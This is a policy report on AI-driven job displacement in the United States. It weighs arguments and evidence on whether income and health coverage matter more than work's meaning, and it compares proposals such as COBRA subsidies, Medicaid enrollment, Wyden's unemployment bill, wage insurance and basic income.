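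A job also matters because of the history a person has with it. Scripter holds that much of life's meaning comes from commitments, projects and identities that people build up over years. Someone who has driven trucks for decades, and sees life on the road as part of who they are, can't easily switch to music or sport. They may lack the training and, more importantly, may not care about the new activity. Scripter calls this the "accessibility problem", where a source of meaning exists but the person can't draw on it.

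Scripter also distinguishes a "meaning whack," one person's sudden loss of a source of meaning, from a "meaning wipe," the loss of a whole kind of source, such as an occupation. An ordinary layoff usually causes only a whack, because other employers still need the same work, while automation across a whole industry can cause both.

Scripter doesn't try to estimate how many people are so attached to their work, but expects some especially adaptable people to cope easily. The loss may also fall mainly on the generation that lives through the change, since people who never had an occupation have none to grieve for. The premise that people can find the goods of work elsewhere therefore holds in general but is probably false for some people who lose a long career in their fifties.

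Scripter also quotes Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who studied rising deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol among working-class Americans. They blame "the loss of meaning, of dignity, of pride, and of self-respect" more than the loss of money. If they are right, meaning may matter more than the argument for security allows. But they trace the loss of meaning to the loss of marriages and communities after good jobs disappeared, and they argue that the cost of job-based insurance helped destroy those jobs. So an economic loss can lead to despair even when lost meaning is the main cause.

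Scripter partly agrees in practice with those who put security first, suspecting that a basic income will be necessary but arguing that it won't be enough. Yet if some losses are permanent, providing security now and meaning later can't make up for them. For the trucker, the time to ask about meaning was before the layoff, when the company was deciding whether and how fast to replace its drivers. Scripter has some sympathy for proposals to slow the development and adoption of AI. The claim that security comes first is about what to do after people lose their jobs, so it can't settle whether they should lose them.

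### Being useful to strangers

Social contribution may be the one good that people can't find outside work. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns argue that this follows from what work is. *Should We Mourn the Loss of Work?*, a summary of their argument on Justice Everywhere, gives the example that volunteering at a food bank is work and going for a jog isn't. If machines did nearly everything, people could still cheer up a friend with a round of golf. But robots would build any house a stranger needed, so people who built one for fun would be playing a game.

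Althorpe and Finneron-Burns then argue that this loss might not matter much. They say contributing is valuable now because people depend on one another's work. If machines ended that dependence, contributing would become less valuable, and it would be a mistake to impose today's values on people living in such a different world.

That reply is hard to assess, because people may still want to be needed when they no longer are. Keynes expected people to want some work for "many ages to come", and thought that three hours a day would satisfy most of them. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect emotional care, such as listening to an elderly person's stories, to remain human work, since machines can't feel. That work may be less secure than they think, because Amodei writes that many people already find it easier to talk about personal problems with an AI than with a therapist. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns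 could answer that this isn't really care.

The objection is much weaker for people who lose their jobs in 2026. There is still plenty of useful work that machines don't do. Food banks need volunteers, and many old people have nobody to talk to. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns say explicitly that they are not writing about the near future. Ruth could start at a food bank next week. Victor could too, unless his contract also forbids unpaid work, which would leave him almost no way to contribute to society. Nina could do so only if she had another way to pay her rent.

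### The sense in which security comes first

A household like Nina's has to deal with material security before meaning. Nina has a deadline for choosing a new plan and may need a prescription within a week, but she has no deadline for deciding what her life is for. This order applies to what people have to do and not to what they feel, because all four colleagues will notice who is missing at lunch on the first day. It also depends on circumstances, since Paul can arrange his insurance in an afternoon and Ruth and Victor have nothing to do.

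People can find meaning without material security, but they have far less say in where they find it, and they may have no real chance at sources of meaning that take years to develop. Security is therefore a condition for meaning only in a weaker sense than the argument's full conclusion requires, but this is enough to show that policies to help displaced people find purpose will do little for those who can't pay for medical care.

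The premises don't show that security matters more than meaning, and that is probably false as a general claim. Gheaus and Herzog make the more limited claim that when resources are scarce, income may justifiably have the highest priority because it is the universal means of meeting basic needs, but that many societies can now afford to consider the other goods of work as well. The United States is rich enough to do both, even though Nina's household isn't. Someone deciding what help to send her this month should put her son's coverage first, but that doesn't justify a government ignoring what people will do all day when it plans for the next 20 years.

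The most secure of the three premises is that Americans who lose a job often lose the means to look for meaning elsewhere. It is also the one that a change in the law could make false. If Congress guaranteed everyone medical coverage and an adequate income, Nina would be in Ruth's position, and her first problem would be how to spend her time.

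## What people lose besides pay and insurance

A displaced worker who kept a full salary and a health plan, like the invented Victor, would still lose whatever else the job provided. Researchers have tried to measure that loss separately from the loss of money, which is hard because a layoff usually causes both. Some have asked workers what they would do with a guaranteed income. Others have followed people whose status changed while their income hardly did, and one team paid some people to work and paid others the same amount to answer a few questions.

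### Jahoda's hidden benefits of work

Much of this research goes back to Marienthal, an Austrian town whose industry collapsed in the depression of the 1930s. In a study by the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and two colleagues, a woman who had lost her factory job there said that the day she could go back would be the happiest of her life, and "not only for the money". *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes her as early evidence that unemployed people lose more than income.

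Jahoda later called income the "manifest" benefit of a job, the one people take it for. She thought a job also had five "latent" benefits that nobody intends: a structure for the day, contact with other people, status and identity, regular activity, and a share in purposes larger than one's own. In her view, unemployed people become distressed mainly because they lose these latent benefits, so replacing their pay would not relieve most of their distress.

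The psychologist David Fryer argued that unemployment wears people down mainly because financial strain keeps them from planning ahead or controlling what happens to them. Creed and Macintyre compared financial strain with the loss of work's other benefits among unemployed people in Australia. Financial strain predicted wellbeing best. Status, time structure and collective purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't rule out that people who were already depressed judged their finances more harshly.

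*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews this debate and concludes that both explanations are necessary. It also cites European surveys in which unemployed people saw their friends and family about as much as anyone else. When they had dropped out of clubs and outings that cost money, it was largely because of poverty. So at least one of Jahoda's hidden benefits seems to depend more on income than on having a workplace.

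### What workers say they would do with a guaranteed salary

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to put a price on these benefits. For the paper, the polling organization More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, an AI company that supported the survey.

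Jacobs starts from a simple model. A job gives a person pay and some non-monetary goods. Life without the job also offers some of these goods, such as time with friends. The smallest guaranteed income that would persuade the person to leave is then:

income needed = pay + (goods from the job − goods outside it) ÷ value of a dollar

Suppose a clerk earns $70,000 a year and values the colleagues and pride that come with the job at another $9,000. With more free time, the clerk could find $4,000 worth of the same things elsewhere. The clerk would need $75,000 a year to leave, so a guarantee of $70,000 would leave a $5,000 loss uncovered.

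Jacobs first had workers rate the importance of various job features, then grouped them by the type of feature they rated highest on average. Of the 6,224 people Jacobs could classify, 26 percent valued work mainly for pay and benefits. A third valued it for its own sake, meaning for a sense of purpose, learning or contributing to society. Another 23 percent put the community at work first, and 17 percent put status first.

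The share of people who value work for its own sake hardly varies with income. It is 32 percent in the lowest-earning third of households and 34 percent in the highest. It is 31 percent among service and sales workers and 38 percent among professionals. This is evidence that caring about the meaning of work isn't limited to well-paid people.

The shares depend on how Jacobs broke ties, though. About 2,000 people gave their top score to two or three kinds of benefit, and Jacobs assigned them to whichever of those was rarest in the workforce, often a non-monetary one. Many of the 74 percent whom Jacobs counts as attached to work for non-monetary reasons had therefore rated pay just as highly. Jacobs left out 771 people who gave all four kinds the same score.

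Jacobs then offered everyone who had a job a guaranteed income to leave it. The offer started at 60 percent of their current salary and rose in steps of 10 points to 120 percent. Just over half would have left for 80 percent of their salary, and about 75 percent would have left for all of it. One in five refused even 120 percent. Refusals were about as common among low earners (21 percent) as among high earners (22 percent), but more common among people who valued work for its own sake (23 percent) than among those who valued it for pay and benefits (14 percent).

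The model implies that if someone would give up a job for 80 percent of its pay, the job's other benefits are worth less to them than the free time it takes up. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that most people value their work for non-monetary reasons. One explanation is that people can value their colleagues and still find the job a burden on balance. Another is that a guaranteed $56,000 may be worth more than a $70,000 salary that could end next year. Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them accepted lower offers, as they would if they valued security, although Jacobs points out that general pessimism could produce the same pattern.

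No one in the survey had to leave a job, and real behavior looks different. In the studies of American and Swedish lottery winners that Chan and colleagues review, 85 to 89 percent kept working. In one American study, the average prize was $7.2 million in today's money. Many Swedish winners worked less, by cutting their hours or taking a few weeks of unpaid leave. But a lottery winner can keep both the prize and the job, while Jacobs's respondents had to choose between an income and their job. Together, the results suggest that many people want to keep some work but wouldn't give up much income to keep their current job.

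### Americans and Danes

Comparing the four countries shows how far the answers may depend on where medical care comes from.

| Country | Mainly for pay and benefits | For its own sake | For community | For status | Would refuse 120% of salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38% | 34% | 18% | 11% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 32% | 34% | 24% | 10% | 16% |
| Denmark | 19% | 30% | 28% | 22% | 18% |
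| India | 15% | 35% | 22% | 27% | 29% |

The Indian figures describe mostly urban graduates because the survey was online. Americans are twice as likely as Danes to value work mainly for pay and benefits, and Jacobs connects this with the weaker American safety net. Part of the gap may come from the survey's wording, since "Benefits (e.g., healthcare, pension, paid leave)" is one of only two items in the score for pay and benefits. Americans may rate benefits as very important because their health insurance often comes through a job, whereas Danes have medical care whether or not they work.

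Health insurance can't explain the whole gap, because the British also have public medical care and answered much more like Americans than like Danes. Denmark supports people who lose their jobs more generously than either country, which may matter more than health insurance. With only four countries, it is impossible to separate the effect of that support from a difference in culture.

Jacobs's offer to leave work kept healthcare, pension and paid leave intact. This matters especially for the American answers, because an American earning $60,000 with an average family plan gets about $20,800 a year from the employer toward the premium. An offer of 120 percent of salary adds only $12,000, so without the health plan the worker would be $8,800 worse off and would have a purely financial reason to refuse. Keeping the benefits makes the refusals a better measure of attachment to work. Some Americans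 may have overlooked or doubted that detail, but Americans and Danes refused at the same rate, which suggests that worry about insurance did not drive many of the refusals.

The survey therefore shows what Americans think they would do if both their pay and their coverage were secure. It provides little evidence of how they would respond to an income guarantee that left insurance with the employer, though fewer would probably accept one.

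### When unemployed people retire

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, used retirement as a case where an unemployed person's standing changes and little else does. A man of 62 who starts drawing a pension after two years out of work still has no job, and his days look much the same, but people no longer expect him to work.

The researchers used a German survey that interviews the same people every year. A 2011 version of the paper, which covers 1984 to 2009, compares 696 people who retired after at least two years of unemployment with about 2,100 who retired from a job. On a scale from 0 to 10, average life satisfaction rose from 6.1 to 6.5 when the unemployed retired, and stayed at 7.2 among those who had been working. The researchers write on the economics site VoxEU that marriage raises life satisfaction by only about 0.2 points.

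When the unemployed people retired, their household income, adjusted for household size, rose by 6.2 percent. Their gain in life satisfaction remained after the researchers allowed for changes in income and health, but it was clearer for men. Women who had never been unemployed before the spell that ended in retirement had almost no gain in life satisfaction.

Hetschko and colleagues explain the result through identity. People feel worse when they fall short of what society expects of someone like them, and retirees are no longer expected to work. In 2011 the researchers concluded that lost identity alone accounted for the lasting unhappiness of unemployed people, since retiring restored their satisfaction without giving them new contacts or a timetable. One study is not enough to support that conclusion, and in a later summary of the published article they say that lost identity explains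 the harm "at least to some extent".

Retirement also changes how secure an income is. Unemployment benefits can run out, and in Germany they usually require people to look for work, while a pension lasts for life. The VoxEU summary reports that men who were still looking for a job just before they retired gained nearly 0.7 points, compared with about 0.3 for men who weren't. The larger gain could come from relief at no longer having to meet an expectation, or at no longer having to send applications. The study holds the amount of money nearly fixed but not its reliability, which is part of material security.

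Germany is in one respect a better place to run this test than the United States. German workers keep their medical cover when they lose a job, so retirement doesn't change it. An unemployed American who turns 65 gets Medicare, so a rise in life satisfaction at that age might reflect the insurance as much as the change from unemployed to retired.

The study applies less well to people displaced in mid-career. A laid-off clerk of 40 can't escape the expectation to work by retiring and, unlike most 62-year-olds, may expect to start again. The study also included only people who said they did not intend to return to work.

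### Paid work and cash in a refugee camp

Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees from Myanmar living in camps in Bangladesh, which bars them from formal employment. Only 11 percent had worked in the previous month. The researchers randomly assigned each camp block to one of three groups for eight weeks.

The first group worked about three days a week for the equivalent of $5.30 a week. Four times a day, they walked around their part of the camp and recorded what 15 neighbors were doing. The four rounds took about two and a half hours in all. The second group received the same weekly amount for answering a five-minute survey, and the third answered the survey for 60 cents. If a job mattered only for its pay, the first two groups should have done equally well.

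The researchers combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and several other measures into one index. Compared with the 60-cent group, work raised the index by 0.21 units. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, too little to rule out chance. Workers were 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed than the 60-cent group, and they did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. Eight weeks of part-time work reduced depression by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for a year of weekly counseling sessions for Rohingya mothers.

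Life satisfaction rose clearly in both groups, so money did improve how these people judged their lives as a whole. But after the eight weeks, about two-thirds of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. Most of those preferred it to an easier activity that paid about $2.50, which was more than the average person in the study had saved. The clearest difference was that workers felt more valuable to their families. The researchers found little sign that having company or a sense of serving the community explained the benefits of working, which fits the Australian finding that social contact matters less than Jahoda thought.

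These refugees were very poor, and 78 percent had symptoms of depression at the start, but work gave them something that cash did not. This counts against a simple version of the claim that security comes first, in which people care about status or purpose only once they have enough to live on.

The refugee experiment is weaker evidence against the claim that people need security to find these things outside a job. The refugees found them in a job, and the experiment compared eight weeks of paid work with eight weeks of cash payments, not with a lasting guarantee. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the results to other places and other kinds of work. Losing a full-time career is also not the reverse of starting a pleasant part-time job after years of forced idleness, and a clerk with a hobby and a large family may have more to fall back on than the refugees did.

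### Choice and substitutes

Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared research on the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners, stay-at-home mothers and citizens of Gulf states to learn why not working makes some people miserable and suits others. They attribute the difference to whether people chose to stop working, whether they have other sources of what work provides, and what their society expects and guarantees.

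In large American surveys, over 90 percent of retirees are satisfied with their lives. But between 20 and 30 percent of retirees say they were pushed out, for instance by a layoff or poor health, and their wellbeing falls much as it does for the unemployed. Among mothers in one study, those at home who wanted a job were the worst off, doing worse than those who wanted to be at home but had to work for the money. Workers displaced by automation don't choose to leave their jobs, and an income guarantee doesn't change that.

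Many unemployed people in Germany had to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension, yet they became happier. The effect of having a choice therefore probably depends on whether a person is leaving a job or unemployment.

Volunteering seems to substitute well for some of what work provides, at least for older people. Studies link it to a stronger sense of purpose and better health, though this may be partly because healthier people are more likely to volunteer. An hour or two a week seems to be enough. Few of the volunteers in these studies were looking for a job or worrying about rent.

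In Britain, unemployment hurts people less when their partner is also out of work or when many others in their region are. This fits Scripter's argument that being without a job is worse for a person when most others still have one. High unemployment also made people who still had jobs less happy, possibly because they feared losing them.

### Whether a safety net softens the loss

The strongest support for putting security first comes from comparisons of countries and states. One study that Chan and colleagues review found that plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones. American workers with savings suffered less, but wealth made no difference in Europe. This would make sense if savings protect Americans the way public support protects Europeans.

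Attitudes to work also differ between the two continents, so comparisons within the United States are more convincing. In states with more generous unemployment benefits, job loss raised the risk of suicide less and did less harm to people's ratings of their own health. Americans in different states share a national culture and a federal tax system, though generous states may also protect people in other ways.

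Even in Denmark, with its generous welfare system, deaths among people who lost their jobs in plant closures were 79 percent higher in the first year and still 11 percent higher after 20 years. The increases were similar in Pennsylvania, where displaced men had far less support. Money and medical care may therefore reduce depression more than they reduce deaths, or the two groups of workers may have been too different to compare.

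Chan and colleagues conclude that purely material help is valuable but "highly insufficient". They did not review the basic income experiments, because most people in those studies worked or needed to. Their evidence supports the narrower point that financially secure people can still lose something important when they lose a job. The evidence on the German retirees and the refugees supports this too.

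None of this shows that the loss of status or purpose is larger for people who have also lost their income and insurance. Suppose that losing a job lowers a secure worker's wellbeing by 2 points and an insecure worker's by 5. The extra 3 points could come entirely from unpaid bills and missed doctor's visits, with the loss of purpose the same for both. Or poverty could make the loss of purpose worse by leaving people unable to afford substitutes for the job. The fourfold difference in depression is consistent with both explanations because it reflects the combined effect of all these losses.

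The European finding that poverty keeps unemployed people away from clubs and outings gives some support to the second account, but it concerns only one kind of activity. Chan and colleagues suspect that in countries with weak safety nets, such as the United States, the harm may come more from losing housing or health benefits than from losing an identity. If they are right, money may account for more of the distress among Americans than the German studies suggest. None of these studies can settle the question, because researchers would need to follow displaced workers with and without secure income and medical coverage, and measure changes in their sense of purpose and standing separately from their financial worries.

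## Proposals to protect people's coverage and income when jobs go

Congress can replace a laid-off worker's pay and health plan, though not the colleagues and standing that went with the job. It has paid for laid-off workers' insurance twice since 2008. In 2026, public worry about AI and a coming election led to so many new proposals that Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, called them "a soup, not a plan". They are easier to compare by what they would do for a household. Some would keep the family on its old plan or move it to public insurance. Others would let benefits follow the worker, separate insurance from jobs altogether, or replace lost income.

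### Paying for the old plan

The quickest way to protect a family's coverage is to pay its COBRA premium, because the plan, the doctors and the deductible stay the same. The 2009 stimulus law paid 65 percent of the premium for people who had lost their jobs involuntarily since September 2008, at first for nine months and later for up to 15. The American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 paid the whole premium from April through September of that year. It also gave people who had turned down COBRA another chance to sign up. Both times, employers and insurers charged workers less and recovered the difference through payroll tax credits.

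The table applies each subsidy to the clerk's family at 2026 prices, with a household income of $99,480 for the year.

| Coverage | Family pays per month | Government pays per month |
|---|---|---|
| COBRA without help | $2,406 | $0 |
| COBRA with the 2009 subsidy | $842 | $1,564 |
| COBRA with the 2021 subsidy | $0 | $2,406 |
| Marketplace with a tax credit | $826 | $1,174 |

The existing tax credit helps this family about as much as the 2009 subsidy would, and it costs the government $390 a month less. The subsidy would help the family far more if its income were $132,480, because it would then get no credit and pay $2,000. The 2009 law began to reduce the subsidy only when a couple's income passed $250,000.

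The consulting firm Hewitt Associates found that at large employers the share of eligible workers who signed up for COBRA rose from 19 to 38 percent after the 2009 subsidy began, but more than 60 percent still declined. If the first 19 percent would have enrolled without the subsidy, half of the money went to them. At 2026 prices, the government would then spend about $3,130 a month for each additional family it covered, more than the plan costs. This figure somewhat understates the subsidy's value, because families who would have paid the full premium could spend the savings on rent.

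COBRA subsidies don't help people who never had a job-based plan, or whose employer has shut down and ended its plan. Congress passed both subsidies during national emergencies and let both expire. Workers displaced by foreign trade had a longer-lasting tax credit, which in its final years paid 72.5 percent of their premiums, but Congress let it lapse at the end of 2021. A clerk who loses a job to software in an ordinary year therefore gets no help with COBRA from any of these laws.

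### Medicaid from the first unemployment claim

In a May 2026 column, the labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards proposed enrolling workers in Medicaid when they apply for unemployment benefits. She considers health insurance the biggest obstacle to a good program for the long-term unemployed.

The clerk's family would gain a lot from Edwards's plan. The spouse's salary and the clerk's unemployment benefits come to about $6,400 a month, far above the Medicaid limit of about $3,800 for a family of four. But under the plan all four could enroll, with one application instead of two and no premium to pay. Edwards argues the cost would be modest because children and adults without disabilities are by far the cheapest people to cover, though she gives no total.

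She overstates how hard it is to get Medicaid now. She writes that people must first spend all their savings, but since 2014 most applicants under 65 have faced a limit on income and not on savings. For a household with a second earner, income is the barrier.

Unemployment benefits have been linked to health coverage before. For more than 20 years, Massachusetts used a charge on employers to help people on unemployment benefits pay for insurance. The 2021 American Rescue Plan Act treated anyone who drew unemployment benefits that year as having a very low income when they applied for marketplace credits, which made a benchmark plan free. This did not draw on Medicaid's budget, and it worked in states that had not expanded Medicaid.

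People may be reluctant to leave free public coverage, and the Tennessee cuts of 2005 suggest that public coverage does affect how hard some people look for work. Edwards dismisses this concern too quickly when she replies that such reluctance would reflect the price of private insurance more than the motives of the unemployed. A time limit would reduce the problem, but she doesn't say when the coverage should end. Longer coverage would better protect people with chronic illnesses but weaken the incentive to find a job with health insurance.

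Her proposal would also miss many people. Most unemployed people who might qualify for unemployment benefits don't apply, and new graduates and freelancers mostly can't. Free insurance would be a strong reason to apply, so more people might. Some families would have to change doctors, because not every doctor accepts Medicaid. Congress has just moved in the opposite direction with the Medicaid work requirement that takes effect in 2027.

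### Benefits that move with the worker

A portable benefit belongs to the worker, and each employer or client pays into it for as long as the work lasts. *Business Plan for America*, from Leadership Now, an organization of business leaders, calls for a framework that would let workers keep health insurance and retirement savings as they change jobs. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* also recommends portable health benefits, partly because a layoff can force a family into an insurance network that doesn't include its current doctors.

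Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, has argued for portable benefits mainly for independent workers. A company that gives a contractor benefits risks having a court treat the contractor as an employee, so many companies give none. Palagashvili wants the law to remove that risk. App companies such as DoorDash have also supported portable benefits, and they have an interest in keeping their drivers independent. Unions object for that reason, and they fear that a small contribution to an account will replace the full protections of employment.

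Since 2020, employers have been able to offer something like a portable health plan by giving staff tax-free money to buy individual policies instead of running a group plan. If the clerk's employer had done this, the family would keep its policy after the layoff, with the same doctors and progress toward the deductible.

But the employer's money would stop when the job ended, and a family that had been getting $20,800 a year toward its premium would own a policy it could no longer afford. Portability helps people who move straight from one job to the next, because they don't have to change plans. It does little for someone without a new job unless a public program takes over the payments. Moving healthy employees out of group plans could also leave older and sicker people in plans that keep getting more expensive.

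### Separating insurance from jobs

People would keep their coverage after a layoff if everyone had insurance regardless of work. *Shaping Markets*, from the Economic Security Project, a group that campaigns for guaranteed income, recommends separating health insurance from private employers to soften AI-related job loss. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in 2020 that several versions of a single public insurer would raise federal health spending by $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion in 2030. Total public and private health spending could fall by as much as $700 billion or rise by up to $300 billion. Most of the new federal spending would therefore replace money that households and employers already spend.

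Employers contribute about $1 trillion a year to their workers' health coverage, assuming that half of the 70 million workers on their own employer's plan have single coverage and half have family coverage. Whether workers end up better off depends on where that money goes.

Congress could let employers keep the money they now spend on premiums and hope that they raise wages. For the clerk, that would mean a raise of about $20,800. A worker who pays 22 percent income tax and 7.65 percent payroll tax would keep about $14,700 of it, before any new tax to fund the public plan. Competition for staff should push employers to pass the money on, but Cutler's doubts about whether premiums come out of wages apply here too. A laid-off clerk can't negotiate a raise with a former employer, and people who change jobs just before the reform might miss out.

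A second possibility is to make employers send the government what they now spend on plans. This would prevent a windfall for employers, but companies that have never offered insurance would still pay nothing, and a firm with many low-paid staff would still face a flat charge for each one. A payroll tax avoids both problems, but restaurants and small shops without plans would have to start paying, and graduates would earn slightly less if Finkelstein and colleagues are right, so these groups would have good reason to oppose it.

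Many people who are satisfied with their insurance would also oppose a single public plan, which would replace the job-based coverage of almost 157 million people. In 2013, when the ACA's new standards led insurers to cancel several million individual policies, the anger was intense, partly because President Obama had promised that people who liked their plans could keep them. Ending job-based insurance would affect perhaps 30 times as many people. Supporters can fairly answer that nobody is guaranteed their present plan, since the employer can change it every year and a layoff ends it, but this may not persuade people who feel secure in their jobs.

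In Germany, the unemployment agency takes over health insurance contributions after a layoff, so people keep their coverage even though insurance remains linked to work. An American version could leave job-based plans alone and guarantee only that someone pays the premium after a layoff. It would preserve the flat charge and most of the job lock, but it would cost much less than a single public plan and would not require 157 million people to give up their current coverage.

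### Longer and larger unemployment benefits

On October 23, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026). Senators Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren are co-sponsors. According to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), the bill would double how long people can draw benefits, to 52 weeks, if unemployment jumps. Other sections would raise the weekly amount.

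| | Now | Under the draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Duration in normal times | 26 weeks in most states, 12 in a few | At least 26 weeks everywhere |
| Weekly benefit | About half of previous pay in most states, up to a maximum | 75 percent of average weekly pay in the person's best recent quarter, up to a maximum |
| State maximum | Each state decides | At least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage |
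| Duration in a deep slump | Short federal extensions that rarely start | Up to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent |
| Retraining after technological displacement | No special benefit | Up to 26 more weeks of "transition wages" |
| Gig workers and others without coverage | Usually nothing | A jobseeker's allowance |

Suppose the clerk, who earned $70,000, lives in a state where the average weekly wage is $1,350. The formula gives $1,010 a week, but the state could cap the benefit at $900, so the clerk would get $900 instead of $480. States would have to adopt these standards by January 2028.

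The bill's table of contents lists nothing on health insurance. COBRA for the family would still take 62 percent of the clerk's larger benefit. If the spouse has no job, the larger benefit would make the parents ineligible for Medicaid in an expansion state, because $3,900 a month is just over the limit. They would have to buy a subsidized marketplace plan instead. They would still be much better off, but Congress could let them keep Medicaid by not counting the extra money as income.

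The 52 weeks would also help fewer people than the headlines suggest. Since the Second World War, national unemployment has reached 8.5 percent only in severe recessions, and in November 2026 it was 4.0 percent. If AI steadily eliminates jobs in a few occupations while the rest of the economy hires, unemployment may never reach the trigger. The transition wages matter more for workers in those occupations. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, cites Roll Call as reporting that income support during retraining could last up to two years.

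The bill had a poor chance of becoming law soon. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), Wyden's own announcement, calls it draft legislation, and the published text leaves the bill number and committee blank. Republicans controlled the committee, and Blake reported that the bill might struggle there without support from both parties. Bills that have not passed when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027 lapse, so Wyden would have to start again in the next Congress. This bill already expands one from 2025 that, according to a summary from Senator Bennet's office (2025), would also have added weeks of benefits automatically when unemployment rises.

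Wyden wants data centers to help pay, and a separate draft would place an excise tax on their operators and remove tax breaks such as bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct equipment costs early. In a white paper published in August through the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Wyden says the revenue should help the communities and workers most affected as data center construction continues. Some of it might therefore go to towns near data centers rather than to office workers whose jobs are replaced by the software running there. Senator Mark Kelly's bill takes a similar approach, with a tax on technology companies and an "AI Horizon Fund". In September, Kelly's office collected statements of support in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) from the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, among others.

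Critics of longer benefits say they weaken the incentive to find work. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, cite evidence that unemployed people search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits near an end. They also cite research finding that the best level of benefits is higher when jobs are scarce, because extra searching then does little to raise the number of people in work. A claims clerk who applies for more jobs may only get one that another clerk would have got.

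A clerk who accepts a reception job in the tenth week saves the state 16 weeks of benefits but may earn less for years. The incentive argument is strongest where similar jobs are plentiful and weakest where software has eliminated many of an occupation's jobs. In the second case, Wyden's requirement to retrain is a reasonable compromise, as long as the training leads to jobs. Past federal training programs have a mixed record, though Dynan and colleagues report substantial and lasting gains from programs that screen applicants and train them for industries hiring locally.

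### Topping up a lower wage

Wage insurance replaces part of the pay that displaced workers lose when their next job pays less. Unemployment benefits don't cover that loss. The United States has tried wage insurance within Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program set up in 1962 for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could get half of the difference in pay for up to two years.

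Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive used the age limit for wage insurance to test whether it worked. Workers who lost a job at 50 could claim it, while otherwise similar workers who lost one at 49 could not. According to Dynan and colleagues' summary, eligibility substantially increased employment and earnings in the short run. People earned more mainly because they returned to work sooner. Hyman and his colleagues calculated that the program paid for itself, since the government saved on unemployment benefits and collected more tax.

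That is unusually good evidence for a program of this kind. It also bears on the main worry about wage insurance, that people will settle for a bad job because the government tops up the pay. In an earlier paper, the same three economists and Theodore Naff found no notable difference in long-run earnings between workers who were eligible and those who were not. The main caveat is that the workers were around 50 and had lost jobs to trade, many of them in manufacturing. A 30-year-old designer has more years in which a poor job match could do damage, and might respond differently.

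The payments were also small compared with the losses. Under the half-the-difference formula, the office worker whose pay falls from $80,000 to $48,000 would get $16,000 a year for two years. That total is about a tenth of the $304,000 in pay the worker loses over the next nine and a half years. The trade program got people back to work, but its last version also capped total payments at $10,000, or about 3 percent of the loss.

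Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would create federal wage insurance for workers over a certain age who take lower-paid jobs because of AI. Any version of wage insurance raises a question of fairness, because two receptionists could do the same work for the same salary while one gets an extra payment for having once earned more. Dynan and colleagues suggest addressing this by funding the program like insurance, with a tax on everyone who has a job. A payment of half the difference in wages also includes nothing for the health plan that the old job provided and the new one doesn't.

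### A floor under everyone's income

A basic income would reach the people unemployment insurance leaves out, including freelancers and graduates who never got a first job. It is also by far the most expensive proposal. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest on the debt. If a basic income replaced existing programs to save money, many poor, disabled and elderly people would get less than they do now.

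The effect on work may be smaller than critics fear. Studies of other unconditional payments found modest to moderate reductions in work, but most of those payments were small or made long ago, so they are a weak guide to the effect of $15,000 a year for life. If there were permanently too few jobs, fewer people wanting one would also matter less.

A basic income without a change in health insurance could leave some people without help getting coverage. A payment of $15,000 a year is slightly below the poverty line for a single person. If officials counted it as income, a single adult in Texas with no other income would stay in the coverage gap, eligible for neither Medicaid nor a marketplace tax credit.

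Americans disagree about the best way to provide an income in a future where machines do almost all paid work. In a 2025 survey of 12,000 people that Dynan and colleagues cite, 39 percent chose guaranteed public jobs, 31 percent chose a monthly payment to every adult, and 6 percent chose no general help. Public jobs could also come with health insurance, though the government would need to find useful work for millions of people. Dynan and colleagues think the most promising work is caring for children and older people, because it needs little equipment and many families can't afford to pay for it.

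### If the number of workers falls by 2 or 6 percent

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner tested how such measures would fit with the federal budget under four scenarios for the next 30 years. They chose these as illustrations and declined to say how likely each one is. In CBO's baseline, federal debt rises from 101 percent of national output in 2026 to 175 percent.

| Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in the number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the baseline |
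|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to present income | 39 points lower |
| 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| 0.5 points | 2 percent | The richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| 1 point | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49 points lower |

A fall of 2 percent would mean about 3 million fewer people in work at any given time, with more losing jobs over the years as different occupations are affected in turn. A fall of 6 percent would mean about 10 million fewer. Up to about 4 million people could lose job-based coverage in the milder case and over 12 million in the other, based on the present share of workers with their own employer's plan and including relatives on those plans. These are rough upper limits, since some families would have another plan to join. Dynan and colleagues don't estimate coverage losses, but they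 expect a large loss to increase the pressure for more public insurance.

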